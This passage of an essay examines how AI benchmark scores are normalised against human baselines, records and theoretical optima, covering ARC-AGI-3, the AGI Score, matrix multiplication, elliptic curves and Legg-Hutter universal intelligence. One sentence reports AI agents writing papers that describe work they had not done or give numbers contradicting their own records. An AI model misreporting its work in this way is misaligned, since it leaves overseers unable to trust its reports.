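From July onwards, the results depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. ARC Prize's standard setup is the same for every company and passes on only the notes that a model writes for itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in this setup, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the score tripled when the company turned on two settings,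 one that keeps the reasoning from one action to the next and one that summarises older material when it becomes too long.

ARC Prize now publishes results for both conditions. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). For November, ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the GPT-6.2 Astra score came from the adapted setup. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz gives standard results of 79% for Fable 5.2 and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, so Fable's 97.72% must also come from a setup other than the standard one.

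| Month | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | none reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | tripled, according to OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the last two rows, Fable 5.2 is ahead in the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in the adapted one.

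For comparing companies, the standard setup has the advantage of testing everyone under the same conditions. For comparing models with people, the adapted setup seems fairer, because the human players did not have to forget their reasoning after every move. Harnesses that contain strategies for particular games are harder to defend. In the launch paper's example, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another. General-purpose harnesses can also make a large difference. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own software and 30.16% without it.

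The form in which a model receives the game may also matter. ARC Prize says that people and AI systems had the same information, but people saw a picture. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms, but tried each only once, so the exact numbers mean little. The model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as a table of numbers, and finished in 12 to 24 when it received an image. When it also had a description of the layout and could write programs, it finished in 6 actions, fewer than the roughly 10 that people needed.

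The September results also show how much the cap hides. At its highest reasoning setting and with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Without the cap, a level completed with 51.7% fewer actions would earn 429%. The model actually scored 98.6% in that configuration. Someone who saw only this score might conclude that the model was still slightly worse than people, even though it needed more actions than they did on only a few levels and far fewer on most. ARC Prize could report the model's margin over the human baseline because it had kept the action counts.

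These results surprised the designers, who had expected AI systems to keep needing more actions than people even after they learned to complete the games. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as generally intelligent, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that the real world often lacks.

The score also does not account for cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for a set of 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. A separate competition limits entrants to one graphics processor, nine hours and no internet access. The winning team, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, according to Faisal.

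### The AGI Score

ARC-AGI-3 scores one kind of task, and only up to human level. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to intelligence as a whole. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it uses ten broad abilities chosen from a psychological model of human intelligence. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points to the AGI Score, so a system that masters all ten scores 100%.

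| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

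The points within each ability come from narrower tasks. Mathematics, for example, consists of arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, at 2 points each. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can test a system on them and judge the results. There is no official exam, which makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions, but two graders may give the same model different scores.

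By August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had published only these two totals on the project's website, and none for newer models. The 57% therefore describes a system from 2025 and does not show how the best models of late 2026 would score.

Performance beyond the maximum score in one ability never counts towards another. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a later model that proves theorems no mathematician could prove would get the same 10. If that model still cannot store long-term memories, its total cannot exceed 90%. An AI system could therefore be far better than any human at nine abilities and still score below a well-educated adult.

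Hendrycks and colleagues designed the AGI Score to test whether a system has the full range of human abilities, so strength in mathematics can't make up for a lack of memory. They define superintelligence separately, as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost every area of interest. The score can't measure how far a system exceeds human performance, because a system that just qualifies as AGI and a superintelligence would both score 100%.

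The opposite objection is that the score can be too high, because adding up ten numbers can hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this themselves. A system with 90% and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, making it much less useful than one would expect from its score. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts, and they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total.

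An alternative would be to multiply the ten results and take the tenth root, which gives a low total to any system with a very weak ability. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score 0, because neither earned any points for storing memories, and the total would not show the considerable progress between them. Publishing the ten results is better. The equal weights are also a choice, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If storing memories counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 51%.

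Many well-educated adults would probably not reach 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a full score represents someone "highly proficient" who has mastered all the abilities they test, which is a higher standard than a college degree. Their sample questions include an integral and a request to describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council. They do not report how people score, so nobody knows how far below 100% a typical graduate would score.

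### Which humans?

A human baseline need not be an average or one person's result. It can also be what a group of people achieved between them.

ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC test, has baselines of all these kinds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the test's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. A LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, cites a separate study in which 1,729 people recruited online tried the public tasks. They averaged 64% on the evaluation set, but 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one of the ten people who attempted them. An AI system that scored 80% on those public tasks would do better than the average participant but much worse than the group combined.

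ARC-AGI-3's designers say that people can solve 100% of its games, meaning that at least two of the about ten people who tried each game completed it. Their published results for the 25 public games add up to 342 attempts, and players completed the whole game in 145 of them (42%). The designers made the private games harder than these.

A game can pass a rule that requires two successes in ten attempts even if most people would fail to complete it. If each person independently has a 42% chance of completing the game, at least two out of ten will succeed about 96% of the time. Even if each person's chance were 20%, the game would pass more often than not.

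The human baseline for a level includes only the players who completed it. In one public game, sp80, two out of twelve players finished all six levels, and the median player finished two. Under the rules for AI systems, that median player could score at most 3/21, or 14%, because the first two levels carry little weight. The slower of the two players who finished the last level sets its 100% mark. AI systems scored below 1% in March, far behind this standard, but the gap between them and a typical person in a game like sp80 was much smaller than 99 points.

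Some players could probably have done better if they had tried longer. They received most of their payment for turning up, and unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although the suggested limit was 20. The 42% therefore reflects patience as well as ability. A baseline of people who finished may be a better measure of what people can do when they persist, but it poorly predicts what a randomly chosen person will do in a session at a testing centre.

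The right baseline depends on the claim. To test whether AI can do something no human can, researchers should use the best human result, as Toromanoff and colleagues did for Atari. If the question is whether a system learns as well as ordinary people, an average that includes those who failed is more informative. An employer choosing between an AI system and a member of staff should compare the system with people who do that job.

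Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two in the title, real tasks from Epoch AI's work and judged them by the standard the group expects of its employees. None of the six met it. GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% the same month on ARC-AGI-3, where the human baseline comes from members of the public playing unfamiliar games for the first time.

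## The best known result as the reference

Many scientific and engineering tasks have no panel of human testers like the one for ARC-AGI-3, but they have a record, the best result any person or machine has achieved. If evaluators give the record a score of 1, a system that beats it scores above 1. If they then give the new record a score of 1, all the older scores shrink, although the older systems' performance hasn't changed.

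The "best human" in such scores is often a program that people wrote. *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* (2026) lists the "human best" values behind its scores. The value is 99.4% accuracy for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to be classified, and 83.0% for predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic. If the score is accuracy divided by the record, a perfect result would score 1.006 on CIFAR-10 and 1.20 on the Titanic task, so the room above the record varies a lot between tasks.

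### Matrix multiplication

A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. If both have n rows and n columns, each of the n² numbers in the answer is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a faster method, which people had believed for centuries was impossible, according to Quanta Magazine (2021). It multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. It also works on a large matrix split into four blocks, and each block can be split again in the same way. Doubling n therefore multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, and the work grows as n^2.81.

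The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can reach, to within an arbitrarily small margin. It can't be below 2, because every method must produce n² numbers. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, writes that researchers had brought the record down to about 2.371 by 2024 and that many expected the true value to be 2. The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains since 1987 were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain".

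In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released two AI-generated results that settled the question. The October result was a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. It packs matrix products into polynomial products, which need surprisingly few multiplications. For example, two polynomials with ten coefficients each can be multiplied using 19 multiplications instead of the obvious 100. Mathematicians soon published their own versions of the proof, including *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026).

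The November result proves that no method can do better. If one could, mathematicians could use it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than another theorem allows. OpenAI formalised the result in Lean, so a computer has checked that the exponent is exactly 9/4.

Lower exponents are better, so with the schoolbook method as the floor the normalisation formula becomes:

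score = (3 − exponent) / (3 − reference exponent)

| Method | Exponent | Score with the 2024 record as 1 | Score with the expected optimum, 2, as 1 | Score with the proved optimum, 2.25, as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Record in 2024 | 2.371 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | 2.25 | 1.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

OpenAI's method scores 1.19 against the 2024 record. Once OpenAI's method becomes the reference, the 2024 record's score drops from 1 to 0.84 and the score for Strassen's method drops from 0.31 to 0.26.

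An evaluator who trusted the usual guess would have set 1 at an exponent of 2. On that scale, the 2024 record scores 0.63, which suggests that more than a third of the possible improvement remained, when only 16% did. Even the best possible method scores 0.75, so its score would wrongly suggest that a quarter of the improvement was still achievable.

If a guess at the optimum is too ambitious, the error can go unnoticed indefinitely, because only a proof can reveal it. A guess that is too modest is easier to catch, because a result can beat it. For example, if evaluators had given a score of 1 to an exponent of 2.3, OpenAI's method would have scored 1.07, and they would have known at once that 2.3 was not the optimum.

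Maier suggests that the true value explains why decades of methods stalled near 2.37. It can explain only part of the stall, because an exponent of 2.25 was possible all along and the older techniques reached their limits above it. In October, Amanov and colleagues showed that the ingredients of OpenAI's proof cannot give an exponent below 2.25, but this was also a limit on one technique. Nobody could have known that a plateau at 2.25 was permanent until the November proof, which covers every method.

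With 2.25 as the reference, the best human result from the 55 years after Strassen scores 0.84 and the AI result scores 1. The bounded scale therefore shows both that the AI result is superhuman and that no future system, however intelligent, can score higher. But this limit applies only to the exponent, which ignores constant factors. Programmers can still make matrix multiplication faster on real computers, and Maier does not expect the new result to change practical computing.

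The score of 0.84 also depends on measuring progress by the exponent. Doubling n multiplies the work by 8 with the schoolbook method, by 5.17 with the 2024 record and by 4.76 at the optimum. If evaluators normalised these growth factors instead, the 2024 record would score 0.87.

2 seemed plausible because of the idea that multiplying matrices should take hardly more operations than writing down the answer. That idea is right for some matrices that aren't square. If one matrix has n² rows and n columns and the other has n rows and n² columns, the answer has n⁴ entries, and Amanov and colleagues show that slightly more than n⁴ operations are enough. An evaluator who used the size of the answer as the reference would therefore have been right about these matrices but wrong about square ones.

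### Elliptic curves

Some records have no known limit, such as the highest rank found for an elliptic curve. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b, and number theorists study its rational solutions, in which x and y are both whole numbers or fractions. They can construct all of these solutions from a few of them, and the curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions they need to start with. A curve of rank 0 has only finitely many rational solutions.

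Mathematicians have been looking for curves of ever higher rank for decades. They give each record as "at least" some number, because finding 32 independent points proves that the rank is at least 32 but doesn't rule out a 33rd. Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 32* lists one of the current record curves with all 32 points. The dates and names in the table come from Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

| Date | Rank at least | Found by | Score with 29 as 1 | Score with 32 as 1 |
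|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 28 | Elkies | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 2024 | 29 | Elkies and Klagsbrun | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| August 2026 | 31 | Alpöge and Howell, using Claude | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| By November 2026 | 32 | Elkies, Klagsbrun and Li; a team in Sydney | 1.10 | 1.00 |

A score of 1.10 understates the progress made in 2026. Going from rank 28 to 29 had taken 18 years, but Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Alpöge and Howell announced curves of rank 30 and 31 within a few days of each other. Equal steps in rank also differ in difficulty. One catalogue contains hundreds of thousands of curves of rank 2 but only 19 of rank 5.

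Nobody knows whether ranks have an upper limit. If they don't, there is no optimum to give a score of 1, and every score is provisional. If they do, 32 could be close to the limit or far below it. A plateau at 32 would not show how close the limit is or that AI had stopped improving.

The search so far suggests that the record rank reflects the technique used more than any limit on rank. By one estimate, searchers have checked about 10 billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32. All the new record curves come from a geometric technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. Lewis Combes, one of the Sydney team, told Quanta Magazine that he had half-expected a new record every week after the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared. He sees no sign that anyone has a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

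### Benchmarks with room above the expert

Tests of AI research skill often use an expert's solution as the reference. A well-known early example is RE-Bench, released by the evaluation organisation METR in 2024. It gave the starting program a score of 0 and an expert's solution a score of 1, and it allowed scores above 1. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a more recent test, AIRS-Bench, as 20 machine-learning tasks from published papers, each with a dataset, a measure of success and the best published result. The AI agent gets no starting program and has to do everything from the first idea to the final experiment.

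Evaluators can also leave room for scores above the expert's on a scale that ends at 1. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), the worst existing method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5, which leaves half the scale for improvements. *JANUS* uses the same design for 30 tasks.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose the worst method is 60% accurate, the best is 90%, and the maximum is 100%. On an ordinary normalised scale that ends at the maximum, the best method scores 0.75. Raising every score to the power of 2.41 moves 0.75 to 0.5 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. A new method with 95% accuracy then scores 0.72, which is visibly above the previous best of 0.5, and the maximum score is still 1.

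Most tasks in *MLS-Bench* involve several settings, and the task score is the geometric mean of the scores in those settings. On a task with two settings, a method that scores 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other gets 0.3 (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1) instead of the ordinary average of 0.5. Beating the record in one setting therefore can't make up for failing in another. The record is the best method that the benchmark's designers managed to reproduce, so a score just above 0.5 may still be below the best published result.

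How much a score above 1 means depends on whose solution is the reference. In the ALE-Bench programming contests described earlier, AI systems often beat the median contestant, but most of the recent models never matched a winner.

### Tests made of unsolved problems

If a test consists of unsolved problems, the human baseline is zero by definition. FrontierMath Erdős, for example, consists of 68 unsolved conjectures. Thomas Bloom, one of its two designers, chose them from 652 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. He kept only those whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it.

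GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and the four other models in the study solved none. First Proof (2026) tested the same model on ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved but not published. It answered seven correctly, and the best system answered nine. GPT-6 Astra therefore scored 70% on a test where the human baseline is 100% and 3% on one where it is 0%, and only the second score shows superhuman performance.

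A score of 0% on the Erdős problems means only that the model did not beat the record within its budget. It does not show that the model is worse than people, because nobody else had solved the problems either.

Epoch AI also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. It reliably solved the two conjectures behind the 3%, disproving one in all six attempts and proving the other in all four. It solved three more at least once, including a question that Erdős first asked in 1931. Counting those three would bring the score to 7%. It made a total of 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures and solved none of them. These attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

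The highest possible score on such a test is uncertain, because a conjecture might be impossible to prove or disprove from the standard axioms of mathematics. The uncertainty is greater for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a related collection of about 50 problems in which a program checks each proposed solution. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of these have no solution of the required kind. A system that solved 75% of them might have solved every problem that can be solved, or it might have missed a few.

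The baseline of zero also holds only until someone publishes a proof, because later models' training data may include it. Epoch AI suggests leaving out the conjectures solved before a model's training data ends. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October, so a model whose training data ends after that would be tested on only 51.

Researchers may also disagree about who solved a problem. The people who wrote one solution in the Open Problems collection could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's, so Epoch AI at first credited the people. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was essential but did not work alone.

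Outside mathematics, unsolved problems are harder to grade. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine AI agents on 15 follow-ups that scientists had proposed to their own papers. The scientists also specified the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Each agent wrote all 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the check for honesty, most often because they described work that the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check most often, on 11 of its 15 papers, but it also graded the papers, which may have helped it.

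Here the human baseline is unknown rather than zero. The scientists set the standard, but nobody tested whether a scientist with the same materials would meet every condition. The result shows that the agents fall short of what these scientists would accept, but not whether they fall short of what scientists typically produce.

### What people tried and what they could do

A record shows only what people have done, and they might have done better if they had tried harder. Bloom has made this criticism of his own subject. He writes that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure, and that people had forgotten them until his website made them popular. The solutions were often simple variations on well-known techniques. An AI system that solves such a problem has done something new, but a competent mathematician might have done the same quickly.

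This criticism is weaker when many capable people have tried hard for a long time. Matrix multiplication is one of the best examples, because it was a central problem in its field for more than fifty years and specialists worked hard even for tiny improvements. If an exponent of 2.25 had been easy to find, someone would probably have found it. Understanding and extending a proof is much easier than discovering it, so the fact that Amanov and colleagues published their version only 20 days after OpenAI's preprint is weak evidence that the result was easy to find.

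The elliptic curves are a less clear case. People had searched for decades, but success depends partly on how many curves someone can check. AI brought new searchers and more computing power to the problem, as well as new skill. Elkies and Klagsbrun, who held the old record, are among those who found the curves of rank 32. Dujella, who keeps the list of records, calls AI "a real participant in the search" but points out that a person built the underlying geometric object two decades ago.

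An expert's solution to a benchmark task is often the weakest evidence of what people can achieve, because the expert may have worked on it only briefly. A score of 1.2 against a program that one engineer wrote in a day shows little about what a team could do in a month. Evaluators can check the reference by paying people to try again with more time. If the record rises quickly, the original reference was too low.

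For some purposes, it doesn't matter what people could have done. Someone who needs a faster algorithm or a missing proof benefits from having it now, even if a mathematician would have found it in ten years. But what people could have done does matter for the broader claim that AI is better than people at mathematics or engineering in general.

The choice of problems matters as much to that claim as the effort behind each record. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Epoch AI, points out that companies announce their successes but not their failures. A list of records that AI has broken leaves out the ones it tried and failed to break. If the list is fixed in advance, as with the Erdős conjectures, the failures count too. GPT-6 Astra failed on 66 of the 68 conjectures in the official run.

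## The best possible agent as the reference

Records get broken, and human averages depend on who took part. A theoretical optimum has neither problem, but it is usually unknown. Legg and Hutter (2007) defined one for intelligence as a whole in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and expressed each part of it mathematically. The resulting measure gives any agent a value between 0 and 1, and they identified the theoretical agent with the highest value.

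### Agents, environments and rewards

An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, an animal or a person pressing buttons. An environment is whatever the agent interacts with. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Nearly any task fits this scheme, because the environment determines what earns a reward. Rewards also work for agents that don't understand language, as when a trainer teaches a dog with treats.

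In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

The total reward from an environment can never exceed 1. The coin game could give a reward of 1/2 for a correct guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. Someone who always guesses "one" can expect a total of 0.5, while someone who guesses at random can expect 0.33. The limit keeps the total finite even if the game never ends, and it makes early rewards count for more than late ones. It also requires open-ended quantities, such as points in a game with no maximum score, to be compressed into the range below 1.

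### The sum over all environments

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its expected rewards:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, Υ(π) is its universal intelligence, μ is an environment and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Σ adds up the terms for all environments that a computer can simulate and that respect the limit on rewards. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen computer called the reference machine. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that needs 10 digits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that needs 11 has 1/2,048.

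Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on this principle. For the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the accepted next number is 10, which follows from the rule "add two". An answer of 58 is marked wrong, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

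The sum cannot exceed 1, because no reward total exceeds 1 and the weights add up to at most 1. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, traces the limit on the weights to Kraft's inequality. If a coin toss decides each digit of a program, a particular three-digit program comes up with probability 1/8, which is also its weight. On the reference machine no program is the beginning of another, so two different programs can never both come up, and the probabilities of all programs add up to at most 1.

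The agent with the highest value is AIXI, which Hutter had defined a few years earlier. Before each action, it considers every environment that fits what has happened so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Its value is the highest possible because it uses the same weights as the measure.

AIXI can still do worse than a fool in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter describe a man who offers you twenty $10 notes, one at a time. He gives you each note if you answer "yes", but shoots you if you answer "yes" to the thirteenth. An intelligent player has learned to say "yes" by then, while someone who hasn't noticed the pattern may say "no" and survive.

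Even AIXI's value is below 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that no agent can earn full reward everywhere, because one computable environment gives no reward whatever the agent does. Another always gives full reward, so every agent's value is also above 0. The value of random behaviour depends on the reference machine, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) mentions a "symmetric" choice of machine that makes it exactly 1/2.

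Leike and Hutter also show that no computer program can reach AIXI's value, though programs can get arbitrarily close to it. The measure is therefore an asymptotic metric for computer programs. If a program could in principle imitate a person's behaviour, that person also scores below the maximum and some other program scores higher, so the measure can always register superhuman performance. However, nobody knows where people fall on the scale, so the gap between human scores and the maximum might be large or tiny.

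### A toy case with three environments

Suppose there are only three environments, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, and an agent can earn the full reward of 1 in each.

| Environment | Weight | Human reward | AI reward | Human reward × weight | AI reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1/2 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| Medium | 1/4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.150 | 0.225 |
| Complex | 1/8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.100 |
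| Total | 7/8 | | | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The maximum is 0.875. The AI system outperforms the human by 0.81 to 0.64, and the bounded scale shows this without difficulty.

The AI system's most impressive achievement is arguably earning eight times the human's reward in the complex environment, but this improvement of 0.7 adds only 0.0875 to its total. The same improvement in the simple environment would add 0.35. If the list of environments continued with weights of 1/16, 1/32 and so on, all those after the tenth would together weigh 1/1,024, so a system that went from no reward to full reward in every one of them would gain less than 0.001.

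### Nobody can compute the value

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, even with unlimited time. To find an environment's Kolmogorov complexity, one would have to find a program that produces it and show that no shorter program does. Some of the shorter programs run forever, and no general method can identify them all.

Legg and Hutter reply that they offer a definition rather than a test. They compare it with defining a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many of them. A definition based on a fixed list of checks would be worse, because someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all.

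For a practical test, they suggest generating environments at random, measuring the agent's reward in each, and replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a computable version that also counts running time. The earlier C-Test used that version to grade the difficulty of letter sequences. One of the easier sequences, "a, d, g, j", continues with "m" and has a complexity of 9. A harder one, "c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d", continues with "d" and has a complexity of 14. People have taken the C-Test with plausible results, but it covers only prediction, and the person's answers never change what comes next.

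The reply works as a defence of the definition, but a measure based on a finite sample of environments can still saturate, because an agent can earn full reward in all of them. Hibbard makes this criticism of a later version of the measure, which uses a finite number of environments and so cannot distinguish agents above some level.

### The reference machine can reverse a ranking

An environment that needs a short program on one machine may need a long one on another. The difference is limited, because any universal machine can run an interpreter for any other, and the interpreter adds a fixed number of digits to the program. But each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so a 20-digit interpreter could change the weight by a factor of about a million.

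Legg and Hutter recognised that the choice of machine can change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine is simple. To show what can happen without this restriction, Hibbard constructed a machine on which the one-digit program "1" produces an environment of the designer's choice, giving that environment a weight of 1/2. Every other useful program has to start with a long row of zeros. If the row has 11 zeros, all other environments together weigh at most 1/2,048.

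Legg and Hutter used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue as an example of very low universal intelligence, because it fails at everything except chess. If the chosen environment were chess, Deep Blue would score close to the maximum on Hibbard's machine.

Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI itself can score near the bottom. One can define an environment that gives no further reward if the agent starts with the action AIXI would choose, and full reward if it starts with any other. If the reference machine used for scoring gives this environment 99% of the weight, AIXI, still using its original machine, scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99. Other reference machines can bring any chosen program, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the maximum score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

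In the toy case, no choice of weights can put the human ahead, because the AI system earns more in all three environments. Adding a fourth environment, in which the human earns 0.9 and the AI system 0.1, makes the ranking depend on the weights. If the fourth environment has a weight of 1/16, the AI system leads by 0.81 to 0.69. On a machine that gives it a weight of 1/2 and the other three 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the human leads by 0.77 to 0.45. The full measure always includes such an environment. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because one can always construct an environment that rewards the second agent's behaviour and punishes the first's.

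Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine that would rule them out. One attempt tried to derive a probability for each universal machine from how easily the machines can imitate each other, but no consistent set of probabilities exists. Another idea is to require that the machine and some standard machine can imitate each other using short interpreters, but someone then has to choose the standard machine.

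The theorems rule out a score that is the same on every reference machine. They don't show that sensible choices of machine would lead to different conclusions about, say, a person and a chess computer. The reference machine is part of any reported universal intelligence score, just as the choice of humans is part of a human baseline.

### Do simple environments dominate?

Whichever machine is chosen, a limited number of environments account for almost all of the score. Hibbard thinks this weighting is based on a mistake about what the programs are for. Short programs deserve more weight when they are answers, because simpler explanations are better. But this measure uses programs as questions, and longer programs are usually harder questions, so one could argue that longer programs should get more weight.

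He also explains why no choice of weights can fully solve the problem. There are infinitely many environments and the total weight is finite, so the weights must shrink towards zero as complexity increases. Any bounded score that adds up results over an endless list of tasks has this property.

The toy case exaggerates the effect, though, because it has only one environment for each program length. The real measure can have a huge number of environments with programs of the same length, and their combined weight can matter even though each one weighs almost nothing.

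A short program can also pose a hard problem. A few lines of code can multiply two large prime numbers and reward the agent for factoring the product. Conversely, Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. Their measure gives less weight to environments with longer descriptions, but description length is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the "simple" environments may therefore still be far beyond human ability.

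### Hibbard's hierarchy of opponents

In *Measuring Agent Intelligence via Hierarchies of Environments* (2011), Hibbard proposed an alternative with no maximum, which grades an agent by the hardest class of environments in which it succeeds completely. Each environment is an opponent in matching pennies, a guessing game in which both players choose 0 or 1 each round. The agent wins the round if the digits match, and the opponent wins if they differ. The agent passes if it wins every round from some round onwards. It can take as long as it needs to learn, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure counts rewards from the first step.

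In the simpler version of the measure, opponents differ in memory, which is counted as their number of internal states. An opponent with one state can follow only four rules: always play 0, always play 1, repeat the agent's last digit, or play the opposite of it. The agent can list these rules, predict with the first one and cross it off when it fails, so it makes at most three mistakes before it wins every round. There are 256 possible rule tables with two states, 46,656 with three, and about 10^26 with ten.

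An agent's score is the largest number m for which it can beat every opponent with up to m states. Scores have no upper limit, because for any m someone can build an agent that reaches it. No agent with finite memory can beat every opponent, because a larger opponent can simulate it and always play the opposite digit. If two agents have the same score, the one that needs fewer rounds ranks higher.

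This measure gives credit for success against hard opponents where Legg and Hutter's gives very little, but it has weaknesses. An agent that loses to a single opponent at level 5 gets a score of 4, even if it beats all the others up to level 100. The game also tests only prediction, and a larger memory helps a great deal. Hibbard accepts the role of memory because he wants to measure an agent's success regardless of the resources it uses.

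Hibbard's measure has no maximum, but converting each level m into m / (m + 1) would put every score below 1 without changing the ranking. The two measures differ more in how they combine results. Legg and Hutter add them up with shrinking weights, while Hibbard looks for the first level at which the agent fails.

### Growth rates and infinite scores

Hibbard's main version of the measure ranks opponents by computing time instead of memory. In *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate*, Alexander and Hibbard (2021) separate two ideas in this version. The first is that an agent's intelligence depends on how fast its opponents' computing time can grow during the game before the agent starts losing to them. The second is a particular numbered list of growth rates, which they call somewhat arbitrary. Scoring one level higher on that list gives little indication of how much harder the opponents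 are.

The list also has a limitation that resembles saturation. It can fail to distinguish the strongest agents, even though its score has no maximum, because every agent that beats the opponents at every level gets a score of infinity.

Alexander and Hibbard consider several replacements. One uses ordinals, numbers that continue beyond all the ordinary counting numbers. The first of these is ω (omega), followed by ω + 1 and so on. Each is paired with a growth rate:

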